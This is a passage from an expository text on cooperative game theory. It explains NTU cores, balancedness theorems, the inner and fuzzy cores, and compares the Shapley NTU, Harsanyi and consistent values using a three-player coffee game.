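| 3/2 | (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) | three triangles that meet at (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) |
| above 3/2 | one convex set | one connected set, not convex |

At M = 1, the core consists of three points, one for each player who could get nothing while the other two get 1/2 each. A TU core cannot consist of three separate points. Linear inequalities define a TU core, so it also contains the average of any two of its vectors. Here the average of (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/2, 0, 1/2) is (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), which is outside the core because players 2 and 3 can both do better by working together. For M = 1.2, two players must still get at least 1/2 each, but the remaining 0.2 can be split among the three players in any way, so each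 point grows into a triangle.

Restricting only what the pairs can do makes agreement easier, because it removes objections without removing any agreement. *A look back at the core of games in characteristic function form* (Bhattacharya, 2022) uses this property as an axiom called antimonotonicity, which goes back to Hans Keiding. Under this axiom, no solution point is lost if the smaller coalitions can do less and the grand coalition can do the same as before. The TU core of the majority game is therefore always part of the NTU core.

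### Balanced collections

The bound of 3/2 came from adding up the demands of overlapping coalitions, and balanced collections generalize this method. A collection of coalitions is balanced if each coalition S in it can have a weight w_S ≥ 0 such that, for every player, the weights of the coalitions containing that player add up to 1. The three pairs are balanced with weights of 1/2 each. The collection {1,2}, {1,3} is not balanced because player 2 belongs only to {1,2} and player 3 only to {1,3}, so both weights would have to be 1, and player 1's total would be 2.

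*On Scarf's Theorem for Generalized Cooperative Games* (Bludov and Musin, 2025) explains the weights as shares of time. Each player has one unit of time, and a coalition operates for as long as all its members are present. A collection of coalitions is balanced if the players can divide their time among them with none left over. Suppose each pair earns 1 in a full day. If each of the three pairs works for half a day, every player works exactly one day and the pairs earn 3/2 in total.

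The simplest balanced collection splits the players into separate groups, each with weight 1. Shapley's *On Balanced Games Without Side Payments* (1972) gives a four-player example: {1,2}, {1,3}, {1,4} and {2,3,4} are balanced with weights 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3. Balance can also be tested geometrically. For three players, each player sits at a corner of a triangle and each coalition at the centre of gravity of its members, so a pair sits at the midpoint of a side. A collection is balanced if the centre of the triangle lies in the smallest convex region containing the collection's points. The three pairs pass this test because the triangle formed by their midpoints contains the centre, but any two pairs alone fail because the segment between their midpoints misses it.

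A TU game is balanced if, for every balanced collection,

Σ w_S v(S) ≤ v(N).

A game is balanced if no way of dividing the players' time among coalitions yields more than the grand coalition. We only need to check the minimal balanced collections, which contain no smaller balanced collection. With three players, these are the partitions and the set of three pairs, so the majority game is balanced exactly when M ≥ 3/2.

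### The Bondareva–Shapley theorem

Olga Bondareva in 1963 and Shapley in 1967 proved that a TU game has a nonempty core if and only if it is balanced. The proof that a game with a nonempty core is balanced repeats the addition above. If x is in the core, each v(S) is at most the total that x gives to the members of S. Multiplying each of these inequalities by w_S and adding them counts each player's payoff with total weight 1, so Σ w_S v(S) is at most the sum of all payoffs, which is v(N).

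For the other direction, forget v(N) for a moment and look for the smallest total payoff that would satisfy every coalition:

minimize x₁ + … + xₙ, subject to Σ xᵢ ≥ v(S) for every S,

where the sum in each condition runs over the members of S. The core is non-empty exactly when this minimum is at most v(N). This is a linear program, and every linear program has a dual, a maximization problem with the same optimal value. Here the dual is to choose balancing weights that make Σ w_S v(S) as large as possible. If the game is balanced, that maximum is no more than v(N), so the minimum isn't either. In the majority game with M below 3/2, both problems have the value 3/2. The cheapest way to satisfy every pair is to pay each player 1/2, and the most productive use of time is to run each pair half the time.

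### Scarf's theorem for NTU games

Without transferable utility, adding up what coalitions earn has no clear meaning, but the idea of time-sharing still applies. In 1967 Herbert Scarf called an NTU game balanced if, for every balanced collection, the grand coalition can reach a payoff vector x whenever each coalition in the collection can give its own members their payoffs in x. He proved that every balanced NTU game has a non-empty core, provided that the sets V(S) are closed and comprehensive and that payoffs are bounded once every player gets at least what they could get alone. For a TU game written in NTU form, balancedness is the same as Bondareva's and Shapley's condition.

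*Linear Duality and Its Nonlinear Extension via Topological Covering Theorems* (Bludov, 2026) gives the proof in the form that is easiest to follow. We fix the differences between the players' payoffs, say so that player 1 gets 0.2 more than player 2 and 0.3 more than player 3, and then raise all the payoffs together. At first every coalition can reach the payoffs for its members, but as the payoffs rise, fewer coalitions can. We stop at the highest level that some coalition can still reach, and label the chosen differences with every coalition that can reach it. No coalition can improve on these payoffs, because one that could give all its members more could also reach a higher level.

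We repeat this for every choice of differences. A topological theorem then shows that, for at least one choice, the labels form a balanced collection. Each coalition in that collection can reach the corresponding payoffs, so if the game is balanced, the grand coalition can reach them too. No coalition can improve on these payoffs, so they are in the core.

The topological step generalizes Sperner's lemma, which concerns a triangle cut into small triangles, with each corner of the small triangles labeled 1, 2 or 3. If the large triangle's corners are labeled 1, 2 and 3, and each side uses only the labels of its two ends, then at least one small triangle has all three labels. Shapley replaced the numbers with coalitions and proved that some small triangle has labels that form a balanced collection. The same holds in higher dimensions for more players, and letting the pieces shrink gives the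 theorem the proof needs. According to Bludov's paper, one such covering argument proves both the duality theorem of linear programming and Scarf's theorem, which explains why the two results look so alike even though their proofs are so different.

The majority game with 1 ≤ M < 3/2 shows that Scarf's condition is not necessary for a core to exist. The highest equal payoff a coalition can give its members is 0 for a single player, M/3 for the grand coalition and 1/2 for a pair. The three pairs form a balanced collection, so if the game were balanced, the grand coalition could also give every player 1/2. It cannot, because that would require 3/2, which is more than M. The game is therefore not balanced, but it still has a core, at payoffs where one player gets much less than the others.

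Bludov and Musin study the fractional core, which contains points like (1/2, 1/2, 1/2). It consists of the payoff vectors that every coalition in some balanced collection can reach and that no coalition can improve on. The fractional core of an NTU game is never empty, because the argument above uses balancedness only in its last step. Bludov and Musin also extend the model by replacing coalitions with "firms", each with a list of the resources it uses and a set of payoff vectors it can reach. A firm can block payoff vectors on behalf of people who contribute nothing to it, so the model covers threats and vetoes.

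In these generalized games even the fractional core can be empty. One of Bludov and Musin's examples can be read as a story about two hikers. One can't climb above height 0, and the other can reach 1,000. If both go, the stronger hiker objects, and if only the stronger one goes, the other's time is unused. Bludov and Musin prove that the fractional core is non-empty whenever a certain topological map attached to the game cannot be shrunk to a point. Every ordinary NTU game with at least two players meets this condition.

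### Conditions that are both necessary and sufficient

Scarf's condition treats the members of a coalition alike, so an hour of {1,3} uses an hour of player 1's time and an hour of player 3's. In 1970 Louis Billera dropped this requirement. In his version, each coalition S has a list π_S of non-negative weights for its members, adding up to 1. A collection of coalitions is balanced if its lists, multiplied by suitable non-negative numbers, add up to π_N. The rest of Scarf's condition is unchanged. A game that satisfies the new condition for some choice of lists has a non-empty core.

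This is enough for the majority game. Suppose N has equal weights for all three players, {1,2} has equal weights for its two members, {1,3} puts all its weight on player 1, and {2,3} puts all its weight on player 2. The three pairs are no longer balanced, because none of them puts any weight on player 3. A balanced collection without N must include player 3 alone, so x₃ ≤ 0. It must also include coalitions that put weight on players 1 and 2, and these coalitions can give them at most 1/2 each. The total is therefore at most 1, which the grand coalition can reach whenever M ≥ 1. These weights favour players 1 and 2, as does the core point (1/2, 1/2, 0), although the game is symmetric.

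A game can have a non-empty core without being balanced under any fixed list of weights. Predtetchinski and Herings (2004) analyze such a game, a counterexample of Billera's, in *A Necessary and Sufficient Condition for the Non-emptiness of the Core*. Players 1 and 2 can divide 2 between them in any way. The grand coalition N can give at most 1 to player 1, 1 to player 2 and 0 to player 3. Every other coalition can give its members at most 0. The only core point is (1, 1, 0). Suppose the weights are equal within {1,2} and within N. Then the collection of {1,2} and {3} is balanced, and its coalitions can reach (2, 0, 0), but the grand coalition cannot. Shifting weight from player 2 to player 1 doesn't help, because adding {2} to the collection restores the balance and player 2 can get 0 alone. Shifting weight to player 2 causes the same problem with (0, 2, 0).

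The solution is to let the weights depend on the payoff vector. At (2, 0, 0), the weights for {1,2} can put more weight on player 2, and at (0, 2, 0) more on player 1. Any balanced collection at (2, 0, 0) must then contain another coalition that includes player 1, and no such coalition except N and {1,2} can give player 1 more than 0. So (2, 0, 0) no longer makes the game fail the test. Predtetchinski and Herings proved that an NTU game has a non-empty core if and only if it passes the test for some rule that assigns weights to payoff vectors. The rule may allow several lists of weights at one payoff vector, as long as they form a convex set and vary without sudden gaps.

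Every game with a core passes, because the rule can be built from a core point x*. For any other payoff vector x and any coalition S, shift x by the same amount for every member until it lies on the frontier of V(S), and do the same with x*. Neither shifted vector can be better than the other for every member, so some weights give both the same weighted sum, and the rule uses those weights. If a collection is balanced under them and all its coalitions can reach x, adding up their weighted sums shows that x has no greater a weighted sum than x* under the weights for N, so the grand coalition can reach x.

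Bonnisseau and Iehlé (2007), in *Payoff-dependent Balancedness and Cores*, independently developed a closely related condition. They interpret the weights as the rates at which members of a coalition can transfer payoff to one another. These rates are one for one in a TU game, but vary from point to point along a curved frontier. Their theorem also identifies core points where the coalitions that can just achieve the payoffs are balanced at the rates that hold there. In one of their examples, each player can get 1 alone, a pair can give one member 2 if the other gets no more than 1, and all three together can share 3. Only (1, 1, 1) is in the core, and no set of fixed rates is enough to prove that the core is nonempty.

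The general condition is weak as a practical test, because the proof of necessity starts from a core point and so doesn't help someone who doesn't have one. For games in which every V(S) is convex, Billera had already found a more concrete condition, which Bonnisseau and Iehlé state in terms of the largest weighted sum that each coalition can reach. It requires that weights can be chosen for the smaller coalitions so that, whenever those weights combine into weights for N, the same combination of the smaller coalitions' largest sums is no more than N's largest sum. In the majority game, N's largest sum is finite only for equal weights, where it is M. With the weights used above, the smaller coalitions' sums combine to at most 1, so the condition reduces to M ≥ 1. Billera's condition also covers the game for which fixed lists failed, because it lets the weights for N vary.

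### Markets with convex preferences

Scarf's theorem has been so useful in economics because exchange economies satisfy its condition under the familiar assumption that preferences are convex, meaning that a mixture of two bundles is always at least as good as the worse of the two. A utility function with this property is called quasi-concave.

Suppose each coalition S in a balanced collection can give its members the payoffs in x by redistributing their own goods, with member i receiving the bundle zᵢ(S). The grand coalition can give each person the weighted average of these bundles, Σ w_S zᵢ(S), taken over the coalitions that contain that person. For example, if player 1 would get 3 units of bread and 1 of wine in one pair, and 1 of bread and 3 of wine in another, the average with weights of 1/2 is 2 units of each. With the utility √(xy), either bundle gives about 1.73 and the average gives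 2. Because preferences are convex, nobody's average bundle is worse than their worst bundle, so everyone gets at least their payoff in x. The grand coalition has enough goods to do this because each coalition uses only what its members own, and the weights count each person's endowment exactly once. Shapley also gives this argument for economies with production.

The NTU majority game with M below 3/2 therefore cannot describe such an economy. If it did, the players could average the three pairs' trades and all get 1/2.

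Martínez Mori and Toriello (2026), in *Linear Production Games with Non-transferable Utilities*, apply the same averaging to public goods. Players pool resources to produce goods that everyone in the coalition enjoys, though not equally. In the paper's motivating example, three riders each pay $1 to a bus agency. Riders 2 and 3 live downtown, and either a short line or a long one can serve them, but only the long line reaches rider 1. A plan that spends everything on the long line may be outside the core, because riders 2 and 3 could run the short line at high frequency with their own $2.

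Martínez Mori and Toriello prove that such games are balanced, and therefore have a core, if nobody dislikes any of the goods. If somebody does, the core can be empty. In one example, each of three players has one unit of budget to spend on two goods. Players 1 and 2 get 2/3 from each unit of the first good and 1/3 from each unit of the second, while player 3 gets −2/3 and 1/3. Players 1 and 2 can secure 4/3 each by spending their budget on the first good. To keep them from doing so, the grand coalition must give at least one of them 4/3, which leaves player 3 with at most 0, less than the 1/3 player 3 can get alone.

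Averaging proves that a payoff vector is feasible, but not that it is stable. Suppose two players each have one unit of budget and each values a different good at 1 per unit. If each buys their favourite, each gets 1. If they instead spend both units on a third good worth 2/3 per unit to each of them, each gets 4/3. A core point exists, but combining the players' separate plans does not produce one.

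### The difficulty of finding a core point

In a TU game, one can find a core point by solving the linear program above, in time polynomial in the length of the list of worths. Scarf's original proof also contains an algorithm, which moves from one candidate to the next by a rule adapted from the Lemke–Howson method for finding equilibria of two-player non-cooperative games. The algorithm always stops, but it can take exponentially many steps.

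Kintali, Poplawski and colleagues (2009), in *Reducibility Among Fractional Stability Problems*, showed that this difficulty is probably unavoidable. They proved that finding a core point of a balanced NTU game is PPAD-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem in the class PPAD. Finding a Nash equilibrium is also PPAD-complete. PPAD consists of search problems that have a solution because a path with one end must have another. An example is starting from one dead end in a huge network of one-way streets and finding another, when every junction has at most one street in and one street out and you can look at only one junction at a time. Unless all PPAD problems have fast algorithms, no algorithm can even approximate core points to any desired accuracy in time polynomial in the size of the game and the accuracy required.

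As Martínez Mori and Toriello note, this result assumes an input that lists the coalitions and their efficient outcomes, and that list can grow exponentially with the number of players. Their production games can be described much more briefly by the resources, the production technology and each player's valuations. With this description, even checking whether a payoff vector is in the core is co-NP-complete. If the vector is not in the core, a coalition with a better plan proves this and can be verified quickly, but finding that coalition can be as hard as any problem in NP. The problem stays this hard even if there is only one resource, everyone contributes one unit of it, nobody dislikes any good and the proposed vector gives everyone 1. The same kind of check is also hard in TU production games, but in those games linear programming duality quickly produces some core points.

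The core of these production games is a finite union of polytopes, much like the three triangles in the majority game, so an algorithm that looks for the best core point may also have to search many separate pieces. Martínez Mori and Toriello still developed a method for finding such a point and applied it to Chicago's bus network.

### Changes of scale and the inner core

Cubing player 1's payoffs in the NTU majority game changes that player's limit from 1/2 to 1/8 and bends the frontier of V(N). At M = 1 the core becomes (1/8, 1/2, 0), (1/8, 0, 1/2) and (0, 1/2, 1/2). These are the same three outcomes as before, because the core depends only on ordinal information. Scarf's condition is also ordinal, since it depends only on which coalitions can reach which payoffs.

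Convexity depends on the scale, so a change of scale can make a TU core non-convex. But a continuous change of scale cannot turn a connected set into three separate points. No continuous rescaling of utilities, even a nonlinear one, can therefore turn a TU game into the NTU majority game at M = 1.

The inner core is a smaller set that uses cardinal information. Its definition uses the weighted game v_λ, much as Shapley's definition of the value does. A payoff vector x in V(N) is in the inner core if, for some positive utility weights λ, the weighted payoffs λᵢxᵢ are in the core of v_λ. So no coalition could improve on x even if its members could transfer weighted utility. Every inner core point is in the core, because a coalition that could give all its members more than x does could also reach a larger weighted sum.

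In the NTU majority game, the weighted sum for the grand coalition N is finite only if the three weights are equal. With equal weights, every pair is worth 1 and N is worth M, as in the TU version, so the inner core is empty for M below 3/2. The point (1/2, 1/2, 0) is stable only because player 3 cannot pay player 1 to change partners, and the inner core allows for such payments.

Competitive allocations, in which everyone buys the best bundle they can afford at common prices and markets clear, pass this stricter test if utilities are concave and extra income is worth something to everyone. Let p be the prices and xᵢ the bundle that trader i buys. Choose λᵢ so that it converts trader i's utility into money at the margin. Then, for any other bundle zᵢ,

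λᵢuᵢ(zᵢ) − λᵢuᵢ(xᵢ) ≤ p·(zᵢ − xᵢ).

A different bundle can add no more value than it adds cost. If a coalition redistributes its own goods, its members' new bundles cost the same in total as the bundles they bought, because both cost as much as their endowments. The coalition's weighted sum therefore cannot rise. As a partial converse, Shapley and Shubik conjectured that every inner core point of a game that comes from a market is a competitive outcome of some market that generates the same game. Cheng-Zhong Qin proved this in 1993 under some further assumptions.

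A competitive allocation can lie outside the inner core when a utility function isn't concave. In the trade between two people, suppose trader 2's utility is ab instead of (ab)^(1/4). Trader 2 ranks all bundles as before, so the competitive allocation still gives each person half of both goods. But if trader 1 gets a fraction t of each good, the weighted sum of utilities is now λ₁t + λ₂(1 − t)², which is largest when one trader has everything. The competitive allocation is therefore no longer in the inner core, though it is still in the core.

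Jean-Pierre Aubin's fuzzy core, introduced in 1979, avoids this dependence on scale by letting people join a coalition with only a fraction of their goods. This gives coalitions more ways to object, and under standard convexity assumptions only the competitive allocations remain, even in a small economy, whereas the ordinary core generally shrinks to them only in large markets. In *Non-emptiness of the Fuzzy Core for Exchange Economies with Discontinuous Utility*, Song, Liu and Cui (2026) used payoff-dependent balancedness to prove that the fuzzy core can exist even when utility functions are discontinuous. They require quasi-concave utilities and a stability condition on objections: around each allocation outside the fuzzy core, a fixed set of counterproposals must be enough to block every nearby allocation that is also outside it. In one of their examples, each of two people gets a utility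 of 1 from exactly the bundle they already own and 0 or less from any other. The fuzzy core then contains only the allocation where they don't trade.

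## A trade among three people: three extensions of the Shapley value

When two people trade, splitting the weighted gains equally is enough to determine the value. With three people, a value must also account for what each pair could do alone, which is harder when the pair and the whole group exchange payoff at different rates. The Shapley NTU value, the Harsanyi value and the consistent value are the best-known ways of doing this, and a small game about coffee shows how they differ.

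### The coffee game

Ju and Vidal-Puga describe an economy in which player 1 owns coffee beans, player 2 owns water and player 3 owns sugar. Coffee requires beans and water. Sugar is optional, but player 1 prefers coffee with it. Suppose there is enough for one pot, which is worth 1 to anyone who drinks all of it, except that player 1 gets only 1/2 from a pot without sugar. Players 1 and 2 can then reach the payoffs with

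2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1,

and all three players can reach those with x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1. Every other coalition gets 0, and no payoff can be negative.

With sugar, player 2 has to give up only 1 unit of payoff, instead of 2, for player 1 to gain 1. Sugar doesn't raise the largest possible total, because player 2 could drink the whole pot without it. No change of units turns this into a TU game, because doubling player 1's scale would make the rate one for one in the pair but no longer in the whole group.

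Only the pair {1,2} can object to an efficient split x. It can improve on x if 2x₁ + x₂ < 1, which is equivalent to x₁ < x₃ because the three payoffs add up to 1. The core therefore contains every efficient split with x₁ ≥ x₃, a triangle with corners (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1/2, 0, 1/2). If the pair could transfer its total of 1 without loss, it would object to any split that gave player 3 something, and the core would shrink to the splits with x₃ = 0. Player 3 can get as much as 1/2 because transfers within the pair lose value.

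Guillermo Owen's "banker game" of 1972 has the same structure. Players 1 and 2 can earn 1 together, but player 1 receives all the money, and player 2 gets only a quarter of whatever player 1 sends. Player 3 is a banker who can transfer money without loss. The pair's constraint is x₁ + 4x₂ ≤ 1, and the constraint for all three is again x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1.

### The Shapley NTU value

Shapley's procedure needs one set of utility weights for the whole game. In the coffee game all three players together can exchange payoff one for one, so we take equal weights. Other weights either fail or lead to the same payoffs. In the weighted game, the worth of the pair of players 1 and 2 is the largest sum x₁ + x₂ they can reach, which is 1, at (0, 1). The grand coalition is also worth 1 and every other coalition 0. Player 3 adds nothing to any coalition, and players 1 and 2 are interchangeable, so the Shapley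 value of the weighted game is (1/2, 1/2, 0). Because the three players can reach these payoffs, (1/2, 1/2, 0) is the Shapley NTU value.

However, players 1 and 2 cannot reach (1/2, 1/2) on their own. Their best equal split is (1/3, 1/3). They need player 3's sugar to carry out an agreement that gives player 3 nothing.

The calculation also depends on ruling out negative payoffs. If player 1 could go below 0, every unit player 1 gave up would add 2 to player 2's payoff, the pair's weighted sum would have no upper limit, and the weighted game would not exist. This is a general difficulty with hyperplane games, in which every coalition has a flat frontier but may have its own exchange rates. Yu (2021), in *Hyperplane games, prize games and NTU values*, points out that some of these games have no Shapley NTU value. Yu avoids this by cutting off part of each feasible set, which leaves the situation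 essentially unchanged, and applying Shapley's procedure to what remains.

### The Harsanyi value

Harsanyi's approach, from 1963, builds on the dividends of a TU game, where a coalition's dividend is what it can produce beyond those of the smaller coalitions inside it. In an NTU game, Hart defines a Harsanyi solution by utility weights λ, a number ξ_T for each coalition T, and a payoff vector x(S) on the frontier of V(S) for each coalition S, such that

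λᵢxᵢ(S) = Σ ξ_T,

where the sum runs over the coalitions T inside S that contain i. The payoffs x(N) must also give the largest weighted sum that the grand coalition can reach. They are the Harsanyi value.

The weights in the coffee game are again equal. A single player's dividend is 0. Players 1 and 2 must get the same dividend t from their pair, so 2t + t = 1 and t = 1/3. The other pairs produce nothing. In the grand coalition, players 1 and 2 already have 1/3 each, which leaves 1/3 of the total, so each of the three players gets a further dividend of 1/9. The Harsanyi value is (4/9, 4/9, 1/9).

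There is a shorter route to the same payoffs, which Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, traces to work with Andreu Mas-Colell published in 1989. Paying all players their marginal contributions to the grand coalition usually fails, because these contributions don't add up to its worth. Hart and Mas-Colell instead assign each TU game a single number P, its potential, and pay each player the amount by which P falls when that player leaves. They require these payments to add up to v(N) in every game. With P = 0 for a game without players, this requirement determines all the potentials:

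P(N) = (1/n) [ v(N) + Σ P(N without i) ],

where the sum runs over the n players in N. The resulting payments are the Shapley value. In the house sale, the potential is 0 for single players and for the two buyers, 3 for the owner with either buyer, and (6 + 0 + 3 + 3)/3 = 4 for all three. The owner gets 4 − 0 = 4 and each buyer gets 4 − 3 = 1.

In an NTU game, the players' marginal contributions to the potential, scaled by fixed weights, must give payoffs on the frontier. With equal weights in the coffee game, the pair {1,2} has a potential of 1/3 and the other pairs have 0. The grand coalition's potential P must satisfy P + P + (P − 1/3) = 1, so P = 4/9. Subtracting 0, 0 and 1/3 from P gives the payoffs (4/9, 4/9, 1/9) again.

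Because all players use the same potential, any two of them would lose the same amount if the other left. If player 3 leaves, player 1's payoff falls by 1/9, from 4/9 to 1/3. If player 1 leaves, player 3's payoff also falls by 1/9, from 1/9 to 0. Salamanca (2018), in *A Generalization of the Harsanyi NTU Value to Games with Incomplete Information*, follows Roger Myerson's 1980 work in using this condition, called balanced contributions, to define the Harsanyi value without dividends. Salamanca also lists conditions under which the value exists: free disposal, a frontier of V(N) with no stretch parallel to an axis, and a V(N) that is the sum of a bounded closed set and a convex cone.

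### The consistent value

Michael Maschler and Owen introduced the consistent value for hyperplane games in 1989 and extended it to other NTU games in 1992. It goes back to players entering a room. Each newcomer gets as much as the coalition in the room can give, after the earlier arrivals have kept what they already hold. The coffee game gives:

| Order of arrival | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
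|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 5/12 | 1/2 | 1/12 |

The consistent value is (5/12, 1/2, 1/12). Its payments match those in the weighted game behind the Shapley NTU value in every order except 2, 1, 3. In that order, player 2 holds 0 when player 1 arrives, so the pair can give player 1 only 1/2, whereas the weighted game would credit player 1 with 1. Player 3 then brings the sugar and collects the remaining 1/2. This order has probability 1/6, so the difference moves 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12 from player 1 to player 3.

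Averaging works here because the frontier of V(N) is flat, so the average of points on the frontier is also on it. On a curved frontier, the average would usually lie below it. The general definition therefore starts from a guess of one efficient payoff vector for each coalition. It replaces each feasible set with the half-space whose boundary touches the set at the guessed point, then computes the average marginal contributions in the resulting hyperplane game. The guess is a solution if the calculation reproduces it for every coalition.

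The name comes from a property of the Shapley value. If we pay some players their value and the others divide what remains by the same rule, the others also get their value. In the house sale, paying buyer 3 leaves the owner and buyer 2 with 6 − 1 = 5. The owner could instead deal with buyer 3 alone, pay that buyer's value in the two-person game, and keep 6 − 3 = 3. Buyer 2's alternative is 0. Splitting the remaining surplus of 2 equally gives the owner 4 and buyer 2 1, as in the full game. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that the Shapley value is the only rule that has this property in every game and divides the surplus equally in two-person games.

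In the coffee game, the consistent value passes this test only on average. If we pay off player 3, players 1 and 2 have 11/12 to share and no alternatives, so each gets 11/24. If we pay off player 2 instead, the same method gives player 1 an outside option of 1/4 and a payoff of 3/8. Neither payoff equals player 1's consistent value of 5/12, but their average does. The same is true for the other two players.

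Balanced contributions also hold only in total, not between each pair of players. If player 3 leaves, player 1 loses 1/6 and player 2 loses nothing, because the remaining pair would get (1/4, 1/2). If either player 1 or player 2 leaves, player 3 loses 1/12. The total loss player 3 can impose on the others therefore equals the total they can impose on player 3, which is 1/6.

A game can have several consistent values, and it can also have several values under each of the other two extensions. *Single NTU-value solutions* (Calvo 2004) gives the example of two creditors who each claim 75 from an estate of 100. Either one can collect 75 if the other stays out of court. If both go to court, they can agree on (50, 50), (75, 0), (0, 75), or a lottery over these and (0, 0). The consistent values are (56.25, 37.5), (37.5, 56.25) and (50, 50). Having several values hardly matters for prediction, but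 it is awkward for an arbitrator. The creditors disagree about which value to choose, and a coin toss between the two unequal ones would leave both worse off than (50, 50).

### Where the differences come from

Ju and Vidal-Puga classify the values by whether every coalition uses the grand coalition's exchange rates or its own, and by whether the players share dividends or average their marginal contributions. If every coalition uses the same rates, there is only one weighted TU game, so both procedures give the Shapley NTU value. If coalitions keep their own rates, averaging marginal contributions gives the consistent value. The Harsanyi value is a hybrid, since it limits the pair to payoffs the pair can actually achieve but uses the grand coalition's weights to define equal dividends.

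This explains the pair's payoffs. In the Harsanyi solution, players 1 and 2 would get (1/3, 1/3) by themselves, which are equal in value at the rate that applies with sugar. In the consistent solution they would get (1/4, 1/2), which are equal in value at their own rate, where player 2 gives up two units for each unit player 1 gains. Ju and Vidal-Puga also list a "consistent Harsanyi value", which shares dividends at each coalition's own rate. On the natural reading, players 1 and 2 would start from (1/4, 1/2) and all three would split the remaining 1/4 equally, which gives (1/3, 7/12, 1/12).

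We can vary the cost of a transfer to see how much the choice matters. Let c be the number of units that one member of the pair has to give up for the other to gain 1 when player 3 is absent. The coffee game has c = 2 and the banker game has c = 4. Player 3 then gets:

| Cost c | Shapley NTU value | Harsanyi value | Consistent value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/9 | 1/12 |
| 4 | 0 | 1/5 | 1/8 |
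| without limit | 0 | approaches 1/3 | approaches 1/6 |

The three values give payoffs of (1/2, 1/2, 0), (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) and (1/2, 3/8, 1/8) in the banker game. The Shapley NTU value doesn't depend on c because players 1 and 2 can always reach a total of 1 by giving everything to one of them. Under the other two values, player 3's payoff rises with the cost that player 3 saves the others. That seems to me a more natural way to treat a middleman, but it doesn't determine how much the middleman should get. Neither does the NTU core, which contains all three payoff vectors.

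The first row is a TU game. The three values agree on every TU game because all coalitions then share one set of exchange rates.

The three values also agree on two-person bargaining, because only the grand coalition has anything to divide and so only its rates matter. The Shapley and Harsanyi values then both require equal weighted gains on the frontier, which is the Nash solution. The consistent value gives the same result for the two traders in the earlier example. The line that touches their frontier at the Nash solution is u₁ + 1.155u₂ = 4/3. The consistent value averages the outcomes of the two orders of arrival, which are the line's end points, (4/3, 0) and (0, 1.155). Their midpoint is the Nash solution, (0.667, 0.577).

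### Two nearly identical lists of axioms

Hart sets three minimum requirements for an NTU value. It should usually equal the Shapley value in TU games and the Nash solution in two-person games, and a change in one player's units should change only that player's payoff. All three values meet these requirements, so choosing between them takes further axioms.

Hart (1985), in *An Axiomatization of Harsanyi's Nontransferable Utility Solution*, derived the Harsanyi solution from axioms that look the same as those Aumann used for the Shapley NTU value. Both lists include conditional additivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. They also require that every game in the class considered has a solution, that every solution is efficient, that rescaling the players' utilities rescales the solutions in the same way, and that the members of the required coalition in a unanimity game share 1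 equally.

Aumann applies these axioms to payoff vectors for the grand coalition, while Hart applies them to payoff configurations, which specify a payoff vector for every coalition. Hart's efficiency axiom, for example, requires each coalition's payoffs to lie on that coalition's frontier, even though the players will receive only the grand coalition's payoffs.

This matters because of conditional additivity, which applies only when the sum of two solutions is efficient. Adding to the coffee game a TU game in which every coalition is worth 0 changes nothing for the grand coalition, but it lets the pair transfer payoff one for one, so the pair can reach everything with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. The result is a TU game whose only value is (1/2, 1/2, 0). Any value of the coffee game is still efficient for the grand coalition after the addition, so under Aumann's axioms it must also be a value of the sum.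 The coffee game therefore can't have any value other than (1/2, 1/2, 0).

In Hart's axiom system, the axiom applies only if the payoffs remain efficient for every coalition. The Harsanyi solution gives the pair (1/3, 1/3), a total of 2/3, but after the addition the pair could share 1. The axiom therefore does not apply here, so it does not rule out (4/9, 4/9, 1/9).

Aumann requires a smooth frontier only for the grand coalition, while Hart assumes one for every coalition. Aumann describes smoothness as "local TU" because a smooth frontier looks flat from close up. Hart concludes that the grand coalition matters more in the Shapley NTU value, whereas intermediate coalitions matter just as much in the Harsanyi value, and therefore conjectures that the Shapley NTU value may suit large games better. The consistent value has its own axioms, which Calvo credits to de Clippel, Peters and Zank (2002)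 and to Hart (2003).

### Solutions for comparable utilities

The weights in the Harsanyi value depend on the outcome they help determine. Ehud Kalai and Dov Samet removed this circularity in 1985 by fixing the weights beforehand. Their egalitarian solutions start with what single players can get, then raise the payoffs of each pair's members in the given proportions until they reach the pair's frontier, and continue in the same way with larger coalitions. With equal weights, the solution of the coffee game is (4/9, 4/9, 1/9), the same as the Harsanyi value, because equal weights match the grand coalition's exchange rates in this game.

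The agreement disappears if we measure player 1's utility in units half as large. The pair's constraint becomes x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, and the grand coalition's becomes x₁/2 + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1. Equal dividends now give each member of the pair 1/2, and then all three players get another 1/10. Player 1's payoff of 0.6 in the new units is only 0.3 in the old ones, down from 4/9. Under the Harsanyi value, the weights would have adjusted and the real outcome would have stayed the same.

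Using egalitarian solutions therefore requires knowing how the players' utility scales compare, so Hart calls them solutions for comparable utilities. They adjust correctly when all payoffs are rescaled by the same factor, but not when each player's payoffs are rescaled separately. As with Myerson's fixed comparison for two people, the answer depends on arbitrary units unless an arbitrator has independent grounds for comparing the players' gains.

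### Bargaining procedures

Non-cooperative bargaining provides a different kind of support for a value. Theorists specify who may make offers and what happens after a refusal, then check whether self-interested players end up at the value. John Nash began this research, known as the Nash program.

In *Bargaining and Value*, Hart and Mas-Colell (1996) gave such a procedure for the consistent value. In each round, a randomly chosen active player proposes a payoff vector that the active players can reach. If everyone agrees, the game ends. If anyone refuses, the same players play another round with probability ρ, and with probability 1 − ρ the proposer leaves with nothing and the others continue.

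In the coffee game with ρ = 0, any refusal removes the proposer. If only players 1 and 2 remain, player 1 would propose (1/2, 0) and player 2 would propose (0, 1), for an average of (1/4, 1/2). With all three present, player 1 can take everything, because players 2 and 3 could get nothing without player 1's beans. Player 2 can also take everything. Player 3 has to offer the others the (1/4, 1/2) they would expect from refusing, and keeps 1/4. The consistent value is the average of (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1/4, 1/2, 1/4), which is (5/12, 1/2, 1/12).

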